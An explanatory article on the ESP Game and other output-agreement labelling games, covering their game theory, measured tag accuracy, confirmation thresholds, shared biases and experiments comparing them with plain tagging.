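# How matching games get people to label images accurately, and where the incentive fails

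## How the game works and when an honest tag pays

The ESP Game is an online game in which two strangers look at the same image and score points when they type the same word. The word is then attached to the image as a tag, which a search engine can look up or a screen reader can read aloud to a blind user. Nobody checks the tags. The game relies on output agreement, a rule that rewards two people when their independent answers to the same input match. This usually yields correct tags because the image is the only thing the two players have in common. But players tend to choose obvious words and leave out specialist knowledge. Two players who agree on a word in advance can also score without looking at the image.

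Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, of Carnegie Mellon University, put the game on the web on 9 August 2003. At the time, no program could tell what an arbitrary picture showed, so search engines relied on the text around an image. Their 2004 paper, *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, reproduces a Google image search for "car" whose first result is a map of Chicago, stored in a file called car.gif. Tagging by hand gave precise results, but it was tedious and therefore expensive. An earlier project, the Open Mind Initiative, asked volunteers on the internet to teach facts to computer programs. Von Ahn and Dabbish did not expect volunteers to label every image on the web, so they tried to make the work something people would do for fun.

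### A round of the game

A player logs in and waits for the next half-minute mark, when the server pairs the waiting players at random. The wait stops friends from getting paired by logging in at the same moment. Partners don't know who each other are and can't message each other. Both see the same image and type any words of up to 13 characters, without seeing the other's guesses. Once both have typed the same word, even at different times, they move on to the next image. In an example from von Ahn and Dabbish, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other tries "handbag" and then "purse". "Purse" becomes the tag, and the other guesses don't count.

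A game lasts two and a half minutes and covers up to 15 images. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, Jain and Parkes (2013) write that every match earns the same number of points, whatever the word, with bonuses for reaching five, ten and fifteen images. A daily scoreboard lists the best players. A pair that gets stuck can pass only if both players press the button, and the image comes back at the end of the set. If an image already has tags from earlier games, the screen shows them as off-limits.

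The game can also run with one player. The server replays the guesses someone made in an earlier game, with the original timing, and the player tries to match them. The incentive stays much the same, since the recorded player was looking at the same image.

Players are told only to "think like each other" and type the same string of letters, hence the name ESP, for extrasensory perception. The instructions don't ask them to describe the image, though many players probably assume that is the task. A Science News writer who had played the game told readers that each player types words that describe the image. But players earn points for matching, not for describing the image well, so a wrong word earns full points if both players type it, and a perfect description earns nothing if the partner types something else.

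Google released its own version, the Google Image Labeler, on 31 August 2006, about a month after von Ahn gave a talk at the company. Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* first described it as a near-identical clone by someone who had attended the talk, then added that Google appeared to have licensed the game. Von Ahn confirmed the licence in a note at the end of Search Engine Watch's *Google Images Labeler*.

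Google cut the round to 90 seconds. It also told visitors openly, on an introductory page copied out in the blog post *Google's Manual Image Recognition* (2006), that they would be improving image search, and asked them to label each image. One commenter under the Techdirt article predicted that people who knew the purpose would type nonsense to spoil it. Players who don't care about points might do so, but those who do care have little reason to, because nonsense scores only when a stranger types the same nonsense.

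The term "output agreement" came after both games. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, credit it to a 2008 article by von Ahn and Dabbish, who had by then generalised the design beyond images and words. Waggoner and Chen's example is transcription. Two people listen to the same thirty seconds of speech and write down what they hear, and both earn more the fewer edits it takes to turn one transcript into the other.

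### Matching as a coordination game

Without the image, the ESP Game is what game theorists call a coordination game, in which the players do best by making the same choice. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of social conventions around a very small one, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out again. Two players each choose A or B. If the choices match, each receives 1, and if they differ, each receives 0. Two drivers choosing a side of the road are in roughly this position. With two tags in place of A and B, the payoffs look like this (the player's payoff comes first, then the partner's):

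| | Partner types "wolf" | Partner types "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Player types "wolf" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player types "dog" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, given what each knows. Both players typing "wolf" is an equilibrium here, since a player who switches to "dog" lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Both typing "dog" is another for the same reason, and the payoffs favour neither. With a real vocabulary, every word gives another equilibrium. The ESP Game's spelling checker held 73,000 words, and two players who each picked one at random would match on average once in 73,000 attempts.

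People can match a partner's choice far more often than chance would predict, and the economist Thomas Schelling gave some evidence for this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) gave a series of matching problems to a sample he admitted was unscientific. Asked to name heads or tails and win a prize if a partner named the same, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Two people picked from that group would match about three times in four, compared with one time in two for a pair tossing coins. Another problem asked people to meet somebody in New York City without arranging a place or communicating. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When asked to guess the hour as well, nearly all of them chose noon.

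Schelling called such a choice a focal point, the option on which each person's expectations of the other can converge. An option is focal mostly because it stands out, and what stands out depends on who is looking. Schelling suspected that Grand Central did so well because his respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive there. Being the only one of its kind also helps make an option focal. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who picked the house all met, while the four who picked a crossroads went to four different ones.

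In the ESP Game, the image serves the same purpose as the lone house. Jain and Parkes give the intuition that players have only the image to coordinate around, so the words they agree on are likely to be relevant to it. A player who types "teapot" for a picture of a dog has no reason to expect their partner to type it too.

This explains why players type something connected with the image, but not yet why a player who thinks the animal is a wolf should type "wolf" when the partner may think it is a dog.

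### When an honest report is the best reply

The model has to include what each player sees. A signal is what a player privately perceives or knows about the image. A strategy is then a rule that gives an answer for each signal, and an honest report is an answer that states the player's own signal, whatever the player expects the partner to say. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if, for every signal, each player's answer is at least as good for that player as any alternative, given the partner's strategy.

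Waggoner and Chen prefer to look for strict equilibria, in which the prescribed answer is better than every alternative, because ticking (a) for every question on a multiple-choice questionnaire takes less effort than answering honestly. If honest answers earn no more than careless ones, people may well answer carelessly.

Suppose there are two possible signals, wolf and dog, that each player types one word, and that the partner reports honestly. A player who has seen a wolf and types "wolf" earns 1 if the partner also saw a wolf and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is therefore the probability that the partner saw a wolf, given that the player did. Typing "dog" earns the remaining probability. The same comparison applies to a player who has seen a dog, so honest reports are a strict equilibrium when

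Pr[partner saw wolf | player saw wolf] > 1/2 and Pr[partner saw dog | player saw dog] > 1/2.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives this condition for signals of "high" and "low", such as two teachers' impressions of an essay: whichever signal a player receives, the partner is more likely than not to have received the same one. If this holds only for players who see a wolf, a player who sees a dog has a reason to lie. With three or more possible signals, the partner's chance of having the same signal need not reach one half, but it must be larger than the chance of having any other single signal.

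The condition does not require the signal to be correct. Accuracy matters only because it makes two people's signals more similar, and a worked example shows how much.

Say that half the images in the game show wolves and half show dogs, and that each player independently sees the animal correctly 80% of the time. A player sees a wolf. Since the two animals are equally common, the chance that the image really shows a wolf is 0.8. If it does, the partner sees a wolf with probability 0.8. If the image in fact shows a dog, which has probability 0.2, the partner makes the same mistake with probability 0.2. Together:

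0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

Typing "wolf" therefore earns 0.68 on average, and typing "dog" earns 0.32. These payoffs are reversed for a player who sees a dog, so honesty is the best reply to an honest partner in both cases.

The same calculation works for any level of accuracy. If each player is right with probability q, their signals agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the advantage of honesty over lying is (2q − 1)². This is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.04 at 60%, and zero at 50%, where the players are in effect guessing. So the incentive to be honest is strongest for images that people find easy to recognise. If a thumbnail is too blurred to recognise, a player loses very little by typing something other than their best guess.

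An agreed tag is more accurate than either player alone. In the example, 64 of every 68 matches are on the right animal, so an agreed tag is right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for each player. This improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the two players make their mistakes independently. If the same 20% of images fooled everybody, perhaps because they show huskies, two honest players would match every time and collect the full payoff, but one tag in five would be wrong.

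In the real game, a miss matters less than in this model because players may keep typing. Someone who has entered "wolf" without a match can try "dog" next, losing a few seconds but not the point. The incentive therefore mainly affects which word players type first. The one-word model still captures the central calculation, which is a guess about what the partner is typing.

### The same word every time

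Honest reporting is an equilibrium in the wolf example, but there are others. Suppose the partner types "dog" for every image. A player who does the same always matches and earns 1, while typing "wolf" earns 0, even for an unmistakable wolf. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so "always say dog" is also an equilibrium, and each player earns more from it than the 0.68 from honest reporting. Frongillo and colleagues point out that in output agreement generally, people who coordinate on a single report each receive the maximum payment. Game theorists call such an equilibrium uninformative, because the answers do not depend on the image.

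Both players typing the opposite of what they see is also an equilibrium. Every tag then misreports the player's signal, but the tags still match whenever the signals agree, so the payoff is 0.68, the same as for honest tagging.

Comparing honesty with "always say dog" gives a second table, in which each entry is the average payoff to both players:

| | Partner is honest | Partner always types "dog" |
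|---|---|---|
| Player is honest | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Player always types "dog" | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Choosing a strategy is also a coordination game, because a player does better by matching the partner's strategy, whether that is honesty or "always dog". The best choice therefore depends on which kind of partner the player expects. Let p be the share of partners who type "dog" regardless of the image. Honesty earns 0.68(1 − p) + 0.5p on average, and "always dog" earns 0.5(1 − p) + p. The two are equal when p is about 0.26. A player who cares only about points does better by typing what they see when p is below that value, and by always typing "dog" when p is above it.

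Von Ahn and Dabbish were counting on p staying small. Their example of the danger was a large group agreeing to type "a" for every image, perhaps after somebody posts the plan on a popular website. They thought this was unlikely to work because the game pairs players at random, so two conspirators would seldom meet among hundreds or thousands of players. With the numbers above, a player who met a conspirator in one game out of ten would still earn 0.66 per image by tagging honestly, compared with 0.55 by tagging dishonestly.

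## How accurate the agreed tags are and what speed costs

If the incentive works, strangers playing for points will mostly type what they see. Von Ahn and Dabbish could test this within months because the game was popular. Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people played it and produced 1,271,451 tags for 293,760 images. More than 80% of players came back on another day, and 33 played over 1,000 games each.

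That comes to 93 tags per player and a little over four per image. By December about 84% of the pool of 350,000 images had at least one tag. The designers had collected the pool by jumping to random web pages and taking every picture except those that were blank, single-coloured, tiny, or very long and thin. So the players were tagging ordinary web images that nobody had selected for being easy to name.

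### How fast a pair works

A pair of players produced 3.89 tags per minute on average. Images with more off-limits words took longer to tag, but the average covers both new and already tagged images because every game contained roughly the same mix of the two.

Von Ahn and Dabbish used this rate to argue that people could tag the whole web by playing. They calculated that 5,000 people playing day and night would put one tag on each of the 425 million images in Google's index within 31 days, and six tags on each within six months. That seemed a modest number of players, since they found more than 100,000 people on each of three popular game sites one weekday afternoon. But people actually produced an average of 93 tags each, and at that level it would take about 4.6 million players to tag all 425 million images once.

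The 31-day estimate correctly treats 5,000 people as 2,500 pairs. At 3.89 tags per minute, a pair produces 233 tags per hour, or about 117 per person. But in their 2008 article on games of this kind, the designers gave the throughput as roughly 233 tags per "human-hour". That is the figure for a pair, so it doubles each player's actual rate.

For two live players, the figure to use is 117 new tags per person-hour. When a recording stands in for the partner, a new tag takes only one person's time, so the rate would be 233 if everyone played alone and every match produced a new tag. Other totals in the 2008 article suggest a rate in between. By then some 200,000 players, averaging 91 minutes each, had produced more than 50 million tags, or about 165 per person-hour. These totals are rounded, and players may also have become faster with practice.

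### Three checks on the tags

For their first check, von Ahn and Dabbish used the tags as search terms. They randomly chose ten tags that each appeared on more than eight images: car, dog, man, woman, stamp, smiling, cartoon, green, Witherspoon (for the actress Reese Witherspoon) and Alias (a television series). They looked at the images with each tag and found that every image fitted its tag. The first 14 images under "car" all showed cars or parts of cars.

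The test covered ten tags with at least nine images each, and there were no mistakes in these 90 or more pairings. That is a good result, but a true error rate of 3% would still produce no mistakes in 90 pairings about one time in fifteen. Leaving out tags with eight images or fewer also favoured common words, and the mistakes may well be in the unusual ones. The test measured precision, the share of retrieved images that fit the search term, but not recall, the share of all fitting images that the search finds. If two players looking at a car had agreed on "road", a search for "car" would miss that image, and the test would not count the miss as a failure.

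For the second check, von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people aged 20 to 25, who had not played the game during the trial, to look at 20 images and type the six words they felt best described each one. For every image, at least five of the game's six tags were among the words typed. This test is fairly easy to pass, because 15 people typing six words each can supply up to 90 words per image, and a tag needed to appear only once. The more impressive result is that the three words people typed most often for an image were always among its tags, so the tags included the obvious descriptions.

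In the third check, another 15 people, also aged 20 to 25, saw 20 images, each with the first six words that players had agreed on. They said how many of the words they would use to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and how many had nothing to do with the image. On average, they would use 5.105 of the six words (85%) and found 0.105 (1.7%) unrelated. The remaining 13% or so had something to do with the image, but the participants wouldn't use them to describe it.

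Both groups saw only 20 images, drawn from the first 1,023 to collect more than five tags, each tag being a word players had agreed on. The average image had just over four tags by December, and images that players kept skipping had little chance of being included. The tests therefore mainly measure accuracy on images that are easy to agree on, where one would expect the fewest mistakes.

The raters also judged whether each word fitted the image, not how much information it added. One image they saw, of a dog, had the tags "dog", "leash", "German", "Shepard", "standing" and "canine". A rater could reasonably count all six as useful, but "canine" adds almost nothing to "dog", and "German" makes sense only next to the misspelled "Shepard". Huang and Fu (2012), in *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games*, cite later work in which a program that never saw the images often matched human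 players by using the existing tags. A word that a program can guess this way may be accurate but add little information.

### What a second confirmation buys

The confirmation threshold is the number of separate pairs that must match on a word before the game accepts it as a tag. Von Ahn and Dabbish used a threshold of one for the tags in these tests, and mentioned forty as an example of a very strict threshold. Raising the threshold makes tags more reliable but produces fewer of them.

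Suppose each pair shown a picture of a fox has a 5% chance of matching on "cat", independently of other pairs. With a threshold of one, the first pair attaches the wrong tag 5% of the time. With a threshold of two, the first two pairs would both have to match on "cat", which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. With three, the chance is about 0.01%.

But each accepted tag now takes two matches, so a pair that makes 3.89 matches per minute produces at most 1.95 tags per minute, and a person's rate falls from 117 tags per hour to at most 58. The real loss is larger, because different pairs can match on different correct words. If one pair matches on "fox", the next on "animal" and the next on "orange", none of these becomes a tag until another pair repeats it.

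The gain in accuracy is also smaller than you would expect from the 0.25% figure, because many pairs see each image and any of them could make the mistake. If ten pairs see the fox, there is a 40% chance that at least one matches on "cat" and a 9% chance that at least two do. A second confirmation still prevents most of the errors, but images that stay in the game longer need a higher threshold.

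In practice, mistakes seem to have been much rarer than 5%. With a threshold of one, the raters found only 1.7% of the tags unrelated to their images, so for image search, removing them would not have been worth halving the output. Von Ahn and Dabbish thought search would improve even if some tags were meaningless, because the methods of the time attached most of a web page's text to each image on it.

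A library catalogue has less room for mistakes, and the Royal Library of Denmark required three players to type the same word for a photograph before it became a tag. The players didn't have to be online together. The library launched its game, Make a Difference, on Facebook in November 2010 with 2,079 photographs by the Danish photographer Sven Türck. Each tag earned two kroner for Save the Children, up to 5,000 kroner. *Data Quality in an Output-Agreement Game* (Thogersen, 2013) reports that 235 people logged in over about two weeks and entered 22,787 words. Of these, 2,516 became tags, enough to use up the whole donation. That is about one word in nine, and an average of 1.2 tags per photograph.

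Thogersen then compared the tags on a random sample of 320 photographs with the subject terms that the library's indexers had assigned. More than half of the tags were related in meaning to one of the indexers' terms. About 60% of these related tags were the same word or a synonym. Another 20% had a looser connection, like "fisherman" and "fishing". In the remaining 20%, one word was more specific than the other, and the player had usually chosen the more general one, such as "sport" where the indexer had put "soccer".

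The other tags may still have been correct. The indexers had given each photograph only 3.5 terms on average, and many of those were place names that players often couldn't have known. Thogersen found more errors, and a few cases of vandalism, among the words that never became tags, so the threshold did filter out bad words. But the rejected words also included far more that were subjective or told a story about the picture. People agree less on such words, so a high threshold removes them along with the mistakes.

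ARTigo, a group of art-tagging games from Munich, lets anyone using its tags decide how many confirmations to require, instead of fixing a threshold in advance. *Field Research for Humanities with Social Media*, by Bry, Kneißl and Wieser, describes the basic version, in which two players see five artworks for 60 seconds each. A word earns points if the partner types it too, and fewer points if somebody else gave it to the same artwork in an earlier game. No words are off-limits, so players can enter the same word again and again, and the database shows how often people have chosen it. The drawback is that players spend much of their time repeating words the database already has.

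Bry and colleagues also tested searches on a small part of the data, covering 100 artworks, 100 words and 100 players. A standard statistical method reached an average precision of 12.2% and a recall of 4.5%. A method that also took account of who had typed each word reached 25.9% and 9.9%. Both methods infer which artworks belong with which words from patterns across all the tags, so the low figures don't mean that most of the players' tags were wrong. In later work on ARTigo, Bry and Wieser (2012) were more concerned about depth than errors. They found that games of this type tend to produce "surface semantics", which is of limited use to art historians who want to compare and interpret paintings.

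### Mistakes that players share

A second confirmation helps only if the second pair would not make the same mistake as the first. Suppose that 4% of the images show huskies that every pair calls "wolf", and that on the other 96% a pair has a 1% chance of matching on a particular wrong word. The average error rate is again about 5%. A threshold of two reduces it only to 4.01%, and even a threshold of forty leaves it at 4%, because every pair mislabels the huskies in the same way.

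In their 2008 article, the designers suggested testing players on images with known answers to make sure that each pair is right at least half the time. If n such pairs all enter the same word, they wrote, the word is correct with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 99.9% for ten pairs. The formula multiplies the pairs' chances of being wrong, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent. Ten pairs looking at the same husky don't meet that condition, however well they did on the test images.

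Shared mistakes can be common. *Social Cues, Social Biases* (Otterbacher, 2018) cites research on Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers answer questions about images of galaxies and other objects in the sky. The majority's answer was wrong on up to 23% of the tasks, and asking more volunteers wouldn't have corrected those answers. Labels for everyday photographs should be more accurate, because most people never have to classify a galaxy.

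Pictures of people raise a similar problem, because players may share a stereotype. Otterbacher (2015) looked for this bias in ESP Game tags in *Crowdsourcing Stereotypes*, and later summarized the finding: people used more subjective and evaluative language for images of women than for images of men, in line with common gender stereotypes. A rater might well accept "pretty" as a tag for a woman, since it isn't a mistake in the way that "wolf" is for a husky. The bias shows up only when one compares the tags for many women with the tags for many men.

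Matching can also make such a difference proportionally larger. Suppose 60% of players would type "pretty" for a photograph of a woman, and 20% would type "handsome" for a similar photograph of a man. Two random players would then both type "pretty" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both type "handsome" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so a threefold difference between individual players becomes a ninefold difference between pairs. With a threshold of two pairs, the first two pairs would both agree on "pretty" 13% of the time and on "handsome" 0.16% of the time, a ratio of 81. These percentages are invented, and they would change if players matched on another word first. But whenever one group of images prompts a word more often than another group does, requiring agreement increases the ratio, and a higher threshold increases it further.

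If Otterbacher is right about where the bias comes from, it is hard to avoid. Research in social psychology has found that people unconsciously use abstract terms, such as "professional", to describe someone who fits their expectations, and concrete details, such as what the person is wearing or doing, to describe someone who doesn't. In an experiment with paid workers, Otterbacher found that the biases grew stronger when the screen showed "popular tags" for the image. The ESP Game also shows earlier tags, as off-limits words, and these may still influence how players see the person in the picture.

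### Games against plain tagging

The 2003 tests showed that the game's tags were good, but did not test whether people tag better with a game than without one. In the second check, the words people typed without a game served only as a standard for judging the game's tags. Huang and Fu measured work done with and without a game against a separate standard, using sentences because a right answer was easier to define. They paid 150 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, five cents each. Every worker rated the same 20 pairs of sentences for closeness in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. Thirty workers filled in a plain form. Another thirty played an output-agreement game, with points for giving the same rating as a partner, bonuses for several matches in a row and a leaderboard. The "partner" was a set of answers from an earlier worker, although the players believed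 that somebody was playing with them. The remaining workers used versions with only some of these features.

Huang and Fu counted a rating as good if it was less than one point away from the reference answer. Random ratings would be good at most a third of the time. Workers who used the plain form gave good ratings 59% of the time, and those who played the game 68%. The points and the leaderboard seem to have made the difference. Workers with points and a leaderboard but no apparent partner reached 69%, while those with a partner but no points reached 64%, which was not clearly better than the plain form.

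The authors explain this with a small model. Each worker gets some satisfaction from doing the job properly, which the model sets at random between 0 and 1, and working carefully has a cost, e. Without points, people work carefully if their satisfaction is greater than e, so a share 1 − e of them do. Points add another reason. Two careful workers always agree, but someone who picks one of the six ratings at random agrees with a partner only one time in six. If a match is worth G to a player, and a share P of the partners are careful, then being careful adds 5/6 × P × G to the player's expected reward. Working out the share that is consistent with itself gives

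P = (1 − e) / (1 − 5G/6).

For example, with e = 0.4, 60% of workers are careful without points. If a match is worth 0.3, this rises to 80%. The effect builds on itself because each extra careful worker gives the others more reason to be careful.

In the experiment, this didn't seem to depend on having a good partner. Huang and Fu found almost no correlation between the quality of a worker's ratings and the quality of the ratings used to score them (0.04 in one version and 0.07 in the other). They suggest that just knowing somebody else's answers would decide their score made people more careful.

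Huang and Fu's measure of quality has a weakness. The reference answers were averages of five other workers' ratings, so the experiment partly tested whether people agreed with a crowd. Huang and Fu also left out five of the 20 pairs of sentences because the most common answer among their own 150 workers didn't fit the reference. They report similar results with all 20, but those five pairs are where one would look for mistakes that many people share. They also doubted whether the results would carry over to images, where the right answer is less clear.

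With images, plain tagging did better than the games. In *Fight or Unite*, Goh, Ang and colleagues randomly divided 103 students into three groups and gave each group five minutes. One group typed one to five words for each image. Another played a matching game much like the ESP Game. In the third group, pairs of players competed, and the first to type a suitable word won the points. For comparison, three researchers with degrees in library and information science had listed tags for each of the 300 images, averaging at least 30 per image. They also sorted the tags into three levels of detail. For a picture of a fruit stall, "green" was a general tag, "fruit" named a main part of the image and "peach" was specific.

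The table gives the average number of words per student that were on the researchers' lists:

| | Plain tagging | Matching game | Competitive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| General words, colours and minor details | 8.64 | 3.35 | 6.78 |
| Main parts of the image | 8.67 | 6.59 | 5.06 |
| Specific details | 1.88 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| All levels | 19.24 | 12.29 | 13.67 |

Students who just tagged the images produced 57% more suitable words than those who played the matching game. Most of the difference was in general words. All three groups produced about two specific words each, and the small differences there could easily be due to chance. The matching game had a larger share of specific words (19%, compared with 10% for plain tagging) mainly because its players typed fewer general ones.

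Goh and colleagues interpret this as better quality from plain tagging, but they counted how many suitable words people produced in five minutes, which depends on speed as well as accuracy. Someone who types 20 suitable words and 20 unsuitable ones scores higher on this count than someone who types 15 words, all suitable. In Huang and Fu's experiment, everyone answered the same 20 questions, so being slow didn't lower their results. Both findings can therefore be right, because playing for points may make people more careful with each answer but give fewer answers in five minutes.

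At 19.24 suitable words in five minutes, a student tagging alone would produce about 231 per hour. The ESP Game produced 117 tags per person-hour, about half as many. The comparison is rough because the images and the people were different, but one would expect a gap of that size when each tag takes two people. In return, the game provides a check on the tags that plain tagging lacks. Goh's team could pick out the suitable words only because three trained researchers had already tagged every image, and images tagged that way don't need the game.

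The game's other advantage is that people want to play it. Goh's students rated the appeal of plain tagging at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the matching game and 4.31 for the competitive one. Many of those who had used the plain version said there was nothing they liked about it. Huang and Fu asked their workers whether they would do the task again without pay. Only 2 of the 30 who had used the plain form said they would love to, compared with 11 of the 30 who had played the full game. The partner seemed to matter more than the points, since 10 of 30 gave that answer after working with an apparent partner and no points, and 7 of 30 after playing for points without a partner. People often say yes to such questions and then don't come back, but the ESP Game's players did. If a volunteer tags twice as fast without a game but stops after ten minutes, 91 minutes of play still produces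 more than four times as many tags.

Goh and colleagues blame the games' lower output on time pressure. All three groups had the same five-minute countdown, so the clock alone can't explain the difference. Players in the games also had to keep up with another person. One student in the matching game disliked having to be as fast as the partner, while a student who had tagged alone said, "I have time to think about the tags to use." In the competitive game, a student complained that the opponent had scored many points "when I was thinking of more specific tags".

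## Why players settle on common words

Players have a reason to type obvious words even without time pressure. If "Ferrari" came to mind as quickly as "car", a player looking at a red Ferrari would still usually do better to type "car", because the partner is more likely to have thought of it too.

Von Ahn and Dabbish noticed that the first tags for an image were often the most general ones, such as "man" or "picture". Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, attributed this to the incentive, since obvious tags are the most likely to match. Jain and Parkes (2008) modeled that explanation mathematically in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* and extended the model in their 2013 paper. In their model, players settle on common words even though rare words are no harder to find.

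### From an image to a list of words

The model deals with one image at a time. Each image has a universe of words, meaning all the words relevant to it that the game's designer would like to collect. Each word has a frequency, and the frequencies add up to 1.

In *The Role of Game Theory in Human Computation Systems*, Jain and Parkes (2009) use a picture of a red Ferrari to illustrate the difference between easy and hard words. "Red" and "car" are easy because they fit many pictures, while "Ferrari" is hard. Suppose the universe for this picture has only four words, with made-up frequencies: "car" (0.4), "red" (0.3), "road" (0.2) and "Ferrari" (0.1).

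Each player makes two decisions. The first is an effort level, low or high. At low effort, the player draws only from the most common words, here the top three. At high effort, the player draws from the whole universe of words. The player draws the same number of words at either level, two in this example, and they form the player's dictionary, meaning the words that come to mind for the image. The draw is random and without repeats, and a word with twice the frequency is twice as likely to come up next.

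The second decision is the order in which to type the words. A player makes it after seeing their own dictionary, but without knowing the partner's dictionary or effort level.

The chance of each dictionary follows from the frequencies. At low effort, the three available words have a total frequency of 0.9, so "car" comes up first with probability 0.4/0.9, or 0.444. "Red" then has 0.3 of the remaining 0.5, a probability of 0.6. Drawing "car" and then "red" therefore has a probability of 0.444 × 0.6 = 0.267. Drawing them the other way round has a probability of 0.333 × 0.667 = 0.222. Together that makes 0.489. The other dictionaries work the same way:

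| Dictionary | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| car, red | 48.9% | 37.1% |
| car, road | 30.5% | 23.3% |
| red, road | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| car, Ferrari | never | 11.1% |
| red, Ferrari | never | 7.6% |
| road, Ferrari | never | 4.7% |

A high-effort player thinks of "Ferrari" a little under a quarter of the time. Each time, it takes the place of a commoner word.

### What an early match is worth

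Jain and Parkes describe the outcome of a round by the word that matched and its position, which is the later of the two positions at which the players typed it. In the earlier example from von Ahn and Dabbish, one player typed "purse" first and the other typed it second, so the match has position 2. If the players have several words in common, the one with the earliest position counts.

A word's position in a player's list is a rough stand-in for when the player typed it. The player who began with "purse" had typed two more words, "bag" and "brown", before the partner got to "purse". The model ignores such differences in typing speed.

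Players with match-early preferences want to match, and prefer to do so at an earlier position than a later one. They don't care which word they match on. Since every match earns the same points, the preference for an early one comes from the time limit. A pair has ten seconds per image on average, and any time they save on one image they can spend on the next.

The time limit was tight enough to matter. At the average rate in 2003, a pair would make 9.7 matches in a game, leaving about five images untagged and just missing the bonus for ten. If players had more time, or if some words earned more points than others, they might not prefer common words. Jain and Parkes also analyse players who prefer to match on rare words.

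Players differ in how much they value an early match. Someone chasing the daily scoreboard may care much more about a few seconds than someone playing to relax. Jain and Parkes avoid having to measure this by comparing two strategies on the chance of matching on the first word, then within the first two words, and so on. If one strategy's chance is at least as high at every point and higher at some point, every player with match-early preferences does better with it. Jain and Parkes's main results for the game's usual scoring are of this kind.

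### Which word to type first

If one player types words from most to least frequent, the other's best response is to do the same. This holds for every distribution of word frequencies and every combination of effort levels, so typing common words first is always an equilibrium.

A low-effort player who has thought of "car" and "red" is more likely to match on the first word by starting with "car", if their partner is also low-effort and types common words first. The partner starts with "car" whenever it is in their dictionary, so starting with "car" gives the player a 79.4% chance of matching on the first word. Starting with "red" gives a 20.6% chance, because the partner starts with "red" only if they have "red" and "road". The order no longer matters by the second word, because the player has typed both words.

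The general proof matches every dictionary that favours the rarer word with a more likely one that favours the more common word, by swapping one word for the other. Suppose a player is choosing between "red" and "road". "Road" is the better choice if the partner has "road" near the top of their list and doesn't have "red" at all, as with the dictionary "road, Ferrari". Replacing "road" with "red" gives "red, Ferrari", which is more likely (7.6% compared with 4.7% at high effort) and makes "red" the better choice. If the partner has thought of both words, the more common one comes first on their list anyway.

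The best order is best only on average. If the player with "car" and "red" knew that the partner had "red" and "road", they would start with "red". Jain and Parkes use this example to show that the equilibrium depends on players not knowing each other's dictionaries, which they don't in the ESP Game.

In another equilibrium, both players go from common to rare but save "car" for last. Each player has two words, so neither would ever type "car" first. A player who switched to starting with it would have no chance of an immediate match, so neither gains by changing alone. Jain and Parkes show that orders running from common to rare, except perhaps for the last word, are the only fixed orders that two players can share in equilibrium whatever the frequencies are.

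But the players do worse if they save "car" for last. At low effort, they would match on the first word 58% of the time, compared with 67% if they typed "car" first. Jain and Parkes focus on the common-to-rare order because it is the most natural of these equilibria.

Players won't keep to the order that would suit the designer best, with the rarest words first. Suppose both players choose high effort and type in this order, and one of them has thought of "road" and "Ferrari". The partner starts with "Ferrari" whenever they have it, which is 23% of the time, and with "road" 39% of the time. The partner probably hasn't thought of "Ferrari", so the player is better off starting with "road".

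This isn't limited to the numbers in the example. Word frequencies in English roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Jain and Parkes prove that with these frequencies, typing the rarest words first is never an equilibrium for players with match-early preferences.

### A simpler model with one word each

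Ho and Chen (2009) used a simpler model. As Jain and Parkes describe it, each player reports one word, and both score if the words match. This is the coordination game of "wolf" and "dog" with a larger vocabulary, so players score the same for matching on "car" as on "Ferrari". To explain why players choose the more common word, Ho and Chen have to add that it is a focal point.

Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, tries to explain more exactly what makes an option focal. In his theory, each player has a private description of the game, in which the labels for the options depend partly on chance. Players choose a rule for picking among the labels, judging each rule by how well both would do if both followed it. "Type the most common word you can think of" is a good rule by this standard, because a common word is more likely than a rare one to occur to both players.

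Jain and Parkes explain the preference for common words by assuming that each player's dictionary contains only the words that player thinks of. A common word is more likely to be in both dictionaries. If both players were certain to think of all four words, "Ferrari" would work as well as "car". Jain and Parkes still need something like Sugden's rule to dismiss the equilibrium in which players save "car" for last, but that is a much smaller problem than choosing among all the words in the language.

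### Why low effort is the best reply

Jain and Parkes prove that when both players type common words first, a player does better by drawing only from the common words (low effort) than from all words (high effort), whether the partner's effort is low or high. Low effort by both players is therefore an equilibrium. The proof excludes only the uniform distribution, in which every word has the same frequency and so no words are most common.

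In the example, a low-effort player starts with "car" 79.4% of the time and "red" 20.6% of the time. Two such players have the same first word with probability

0.794 × 0.794 + 0.206 × 0.206 = 0.67.

A high-effort player starts with "car" 71.6% of the time, "red" 23.7% and "road" 4.7%. Against a low-effort partner, the chance of the same first word is

0.716 × 0.794 + 0.237 × 0.206 = 0.62.

With two high-effort players, it is 0.57. The table adds the chance of matching by the second word:

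| | Partner chooses low effort | Partner chooses high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses low effort | 67% on the first word, 100% within two | 62% on the first word, 93% within two |
| Player chooses high effort | 62% on the first word, 93% within two | 57% on the first word, 89% within two |

Two low-effort players always match by the second word, because two people who each pick two of the same three words must have at least one in common.

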